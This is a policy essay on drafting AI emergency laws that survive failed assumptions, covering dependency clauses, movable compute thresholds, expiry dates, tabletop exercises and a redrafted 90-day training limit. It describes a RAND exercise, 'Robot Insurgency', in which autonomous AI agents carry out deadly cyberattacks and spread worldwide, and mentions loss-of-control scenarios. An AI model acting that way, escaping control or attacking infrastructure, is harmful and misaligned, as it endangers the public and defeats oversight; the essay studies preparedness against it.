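The easiest safeguard to add is a clause that lists what the measure depends on. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points to a precedent in aviation. DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use to build aircraft systems, defines which changes to a tool oblige a company to qualify it again. The company has to prove that a change is harmless. According to the paper, no current AI governance document has a comparable statement of when it stops being valid, so each remains valid indefinitely by default.

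If a bill states its assumptions, a company under an order could argue in court that one of them had failed and that the order was therefore void. The drafter can guard against this by adding that a failed assumption leads to a review and does not cancel the order. Opponents of the bill would still get a list of its weaknesses.

Dividing a proposal into parts that can work separately limits the damage when a condition fails. American statutes often include a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part, and separable parts offer the same protection against practical failures. Suppose a measure has three parts and relies on three conditions, each with an independent 0.5 chance of holding in a crisis. If every part needs all three conditions, the chance that any part works is one in eight. If each part needs only its own condition, the chance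 that at least one works is seven in eight. The gain shrinks if one event could break all three conditions, and it disappears if the parts are useless alone.

Modules may well be useless on their own in a loss of control. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a model already in use, and rates 13 of them against a library of scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would defeat the response. Far fewer lacked a substitute in biological scenarios. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each judgement, and they treat the results as tentative. If the pattern is real, modules will help more after a biological attack than in a loss of control.

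### Thresholds that can move both ways

A number in a statute can become outdated faster than legislators can amend it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 and which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, R1, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but it is so far below the threshold that the example probably still holds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that officials can easily update.

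Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes thresholds that can move in both directions, modelled on the Basel III bank rules. Requirements would tighten when AI capabilities were advancing quickly and relax in calmer periods. The paper adds that companies find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold.

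A simulation in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) casts some doubt on whether updating rules keeps firms from gaming them. When regulators simply updated their rules, about as much conduct clustered just inside the legal limit as under fixed rules. A design aimed specifically at gaming reduced the clustering only slightly, and the paper recommends pairing thresholds with random audits. The simulated firms are not AI laboratories, but a real company that sees a threshold fall can presumably adjust to stay just below it.

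Movable thresholds also give officials more power and make it harder for companies to plan, and they can't fix a badly chosen category. Winter and Bullock point out that European regulators can update much of the EU AI Act, but the statute regulates models rather than companies, so it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

### Signposts, fallbacks and expiry dates

Some assumptions fail through a single event, such as an ally leaving an agreement. A proposal can name that event as a signpost and say what happens if it occurs. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI tools can handle the work of complying with it. An automatic trigger is risky in an emergency, when a false report of a foreign training run could end a pause. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* recommends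 that triggers normally start a review or a closer audit, with notice and written reasons. Staff will be busy in a crisis, so the proposal should also say what happens if nobody finishes the review.

A fallback power lets officials do something else when the main measure can't work, as the Treasury did in 2008. It protects against failures the drafters did not foresee, but a broader power is easier to abuse.

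*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends expiry dates and scheduled reviews so that obsolete rules do not survive through inertia. But renewal can become a habit. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than 45 years. If the legislature has to approve renewal instead, a measure may lapse while it is still needed. Three federal surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on new terms.

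### What exercises have found

The last tool is to rehearse the measure with the people who would carry it out. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first exercise with industry on AI incidents, a four-hour simulation with more than 50 AI experts, according to SecurityWeek. RAND has since run its own series, which had reached 52 sessions based on nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Rich Girven, who works on the project.

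*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that no one knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

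The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could not do both, so a draft that contains only one of these responses assumes that officials will know who caused the crisis. The players also identified steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might have been compromised. Those steps belong in the core of a proposal, and the rest could go in modules that officials use once they have identified the attacker.

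The players also wanted to shut down the most vulnerable systems, but did not know which ones those were or whether the government could shut them down. They asked for a plan, backup systems for critical infrastructure and, in one run, communications that a rogue AI could not compromise.

In other RAND exercises, the players disagreed because of their prior beliefs. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran six sessions of a scenario in which China started a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, in which an AI-designed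 virus escaped by accident. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance, which no shutdown order or compute cap would provide.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played the role of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had funded, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and international negotiations were too slow to help. Then a rival released an equally capable model with open weights, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

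All these exercises tested people's judgement, not whether their decisions could be carried out. Nobody had to serve an order or switch off a data centre. In Robot Insurgency, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and the findings are mostly lists of what participants wished they had. RAND planned later runs to test whether having those things would help.

A practical drill would reveal different problems. An hour's rehearsal with Anthropic's engineers before the June 2026 export order would probably have shown that they could not sort users by nationality. But drills take up experts' time and can narrow what people prepare for. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list.

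*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also been working through what would follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Their planners expect Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly but to face three obstacles: Congress does not understand the technology, the economy is tied to data centres, and nobody can recall open models. OpenAI said it runs such exercises but does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

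### A 90-day training limit, rewritten

The drafting tools are easier to judge in a single clause. This invented one looks clear and enforceable:

> For 90 days after the Secretary of Commerce declares an AI emergency, no person may train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary shall enforce this limit using the national chip register, developers' training records and information from allied governments.

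The second sentence implies three assumptions:

- The register shows where the large groups of chips are. After a blockade of Taiwan, owners might sell or move their chips, and the register would go out of date.
- Allied governments will report large training runs and stop developers from moving their work abroad.
- Developers' records are accurate, and the Secretary can get them.

Three more are inferences. The clause works only if models above 10²⁶ operations are the dangerous ones, if 90 days is long enough for somebody to reduce the danger, and if nobody needs to train a large model to repair the damage. A redraft could read:

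> 1. For 90 days after the Secretary of Commerce declares an AI emergency, no developer may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting work done before the declaration. A developer may use a further 1 per cent of that amount to repair safety flaws.
> 2. The limit applies to American companies and their affiliates wherever their chips are, and to anyone who trains a model on chips in the United States.
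> 3. Each week, a named executive of every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must certify in writing that the company is complying. Knowingly signing a false certificate is a crime.
> 4. This section relies on an accurate chip register, similar limits in allied countries and access to developers' records. The Secretary must report to Congress on all three within 14 days. If any of them fails, the limit remains in force.
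> 5. If the register is unreliable, electricity suppliers must name every site that draws more than 10 megawatts for computing. The operators must declare which AI chips they have there and what they use them for.
> 6. If the Secretary cannot check a declaration from records, inspectors may visit the site. An operator who refuses must stop all AI work there within 72 hours, except for services to essential users on a list that the Secretary published before the emergency.
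> 7. If a foreign developer exceeds the limit, the Secretary must decide within 10 days whether to keep, narrow or end the limit, and must publish the reasons. The limit stays in force until then.
> 8. The Secretary may raise or lower the limit by up to a factor of ten, for 30 days at a time, based on published technical evidence.
> 9. A developer may challenge any decision in court immediately. This section expires after 90 days unless Congress renews it.

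If the assumption about the chip supply fails and the register no longer works, officials can look for high electricity use instead. Running at full speed, roughly 12,900 H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 18 megawatts. The redraft sets the threshold at 10 megawatts to allow for newer chips that do more work per watt. That threshold would also catch many ordinary data centres, whose operators would have to answer a question but could carry on working. A developer could avoid detection by splitting a run among smaller sites, but an executive would then have to sign a false certificate.

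If allies refuse to help, the limit still applies to American companies' data centres abroad. It does not stop foreign developers, so the clause gains less time, and the Secretary has to decide openly whether that time is still worth having. If the developers' data is missing or false, inspectors can visit their sites. The largest American developers have few enough sites to make this practical, though the inspectors may not understand what they see.

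A war over Taiwan could make all three conditions fail at once. Only the certificates and inspections would remain. That is much weaker than the original promise, but more than the old wording would leave. The redraft also assumes that there will be inspectors, electricity records, and a list of essential users compiled in advance, and it still leaves open what anyone should do with the 90 days.

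### Radical Optionality: building capacity first

In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI argue that governments should avoid strict regulation for now, but gather the information and build the staff and authority they would need to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They recommend reporting requirements, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security for model weights and a reserve corps of private-sector experts for emergencies. They also argue that Congress should not cancel state laws before deciding what will replace them. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on this preparation, because they think even a small chance of handling the transition better would justify the cost.

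The published essay lists four assumptions. A preview web page by Winter and Bullock lists a fifth, that the benefits of the technology will probably outweigh its risks. They use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The right-hand columns of the table are inferences.

| Assumption | What rests on it | What a crisis could do to it |
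|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI may well arrive within ten years | Nearly unlimited spending | Make it easier to believe |
| Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks (preview page only) | Avoiding strict rules now | Make it harder to believe |
| Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it | Leaving the choice of measure until later | Force a choice anyway |
| Governments will have to oversee it eventually | Preparing at all | Bring that moment forward |
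| The capacity to govern it takes years to build | Starting now | Arrive before the capacity is ready |

The decision to avoid strict rules in the meantime depends on the assumption about benefits, but most of the plan does not, since a pessimist would want good inspectors too. The ten-year figure is not critical, and Bullock (2026) used 15 years when he restated the argument in July.

The long lead time is more awkward, because it is both the best reason to start and the most likely cause of failure. Many industry insiders told Curi in October that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. If they are right, a programme that takes years will be unfinished when the government needs it. A partly trained agency would still be better than none, but it would need a measure already written.

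The strategy also assumes, without saying so, that a government with good information will get the legal power to act on it in time. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because they think such powers could help a government entrench itself or punish its enemies, and they cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example. But a well-informed official without a suitable power would have to improvise, as Commerce did in June. Mengesha and colleagues' pilot gives some idea of the gap. Mobilising institutions ranked near the top under most of their decision rules. When they counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed models qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share.

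One reader of Bullock's restatement wrote that deciding when to use the new capacity would be harder than building it. Another doubted that agencies could keep expert staff after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court decision of June 2026 that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission. A president who distrusted the experts could dismiss their leaders just before a crisis.

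Governments can use both this strategy and a pre-drafted text. The 90-day limit requires trained inspectors, who in turn need legal authority. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking that its contacts with laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators work. Both preparations are cheap and would help with either approach.

### Objections to designing for failure

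Winter and Bullock's worry about abuse applies to any fallback power. In the redraft, a Secretary could declare an emergency to hurt a disfavoured company, then lower the threshold until it covered that company's next model. The limited range, published evidence and immediate court review make this harder, and a fallback that names a specific action is safer than a power to take any necessary step. None of these protections works if the courts always defer to the executive. A legislature that fears its own government more than an AI accident could reasonably leave the fallbacks out.

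Political realists object instead that detailed drafts lose votes. The redraft is several times as long as the original, and every sentence gives somebody a reason to object. The history of SB 1047 suggests that flexibility may lose more votes than length does. Earlier versions had a definition that regulators could update, and Winter and Bullock think the fixed $100 million threshold was probably added to reassure startups. A drafter could also reassure startups by exempting small companies by name or size, and let regulators update the technical threshold for everyone else.

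Diplomats may prefer vague language for a similar reason. In November 1967 the UN Security Council voted unanimously for a resolution that called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text left open whether that meant all of them. The ambiguity helped to win the vote, and governments still disagree about what the resolution requires. A treaty on AI could survive similar vagueness about its ultimate aims, but not about who may enter a data centre, because inspectors would have to settle that question when they arrived.

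When the policy window is short, an imperfect text may be better than none. Let q be the chance that a draft passes and w the chance that it works if passed. Redrafting is worthwhile if it raises q × w. If a simple draft has a 0.3 chance of passing and a 0.08 chance of working, the product is 0.024. A redraft with a 0.2 chance of passing and a 0.24 chance of working has a product of 0.048, twice as high, although it is less likely to become law. If the redraft's chance of working were below 0.12, the simple draft would be the better choice. This calculation leaves out the harm a bad law can do, including the chance that legislators pass it and consider the problem solved. In the middle of a crisis, though, there may be no time to redraft, and a supporter could sensibly vote for the simple version with an early expiry date.

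An audit of a draft should have a deadline and cover only assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. These limits address a possible objection to auditing, that anyone can find one more assumption and opponents of regulation could demand audit after audit to delay a bill. An audit also publishes a plan's weak points, but Mengesha and colleagues, who faced the same objection, reply that an adversary could work out most of them anyway. Companies are already doing their own audits in private. Curi reports that executives see no chance of new regulation now but still want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. If nobody else examines the drafts beforehand, legislators may have to rely on the companies to explain which ones would work.
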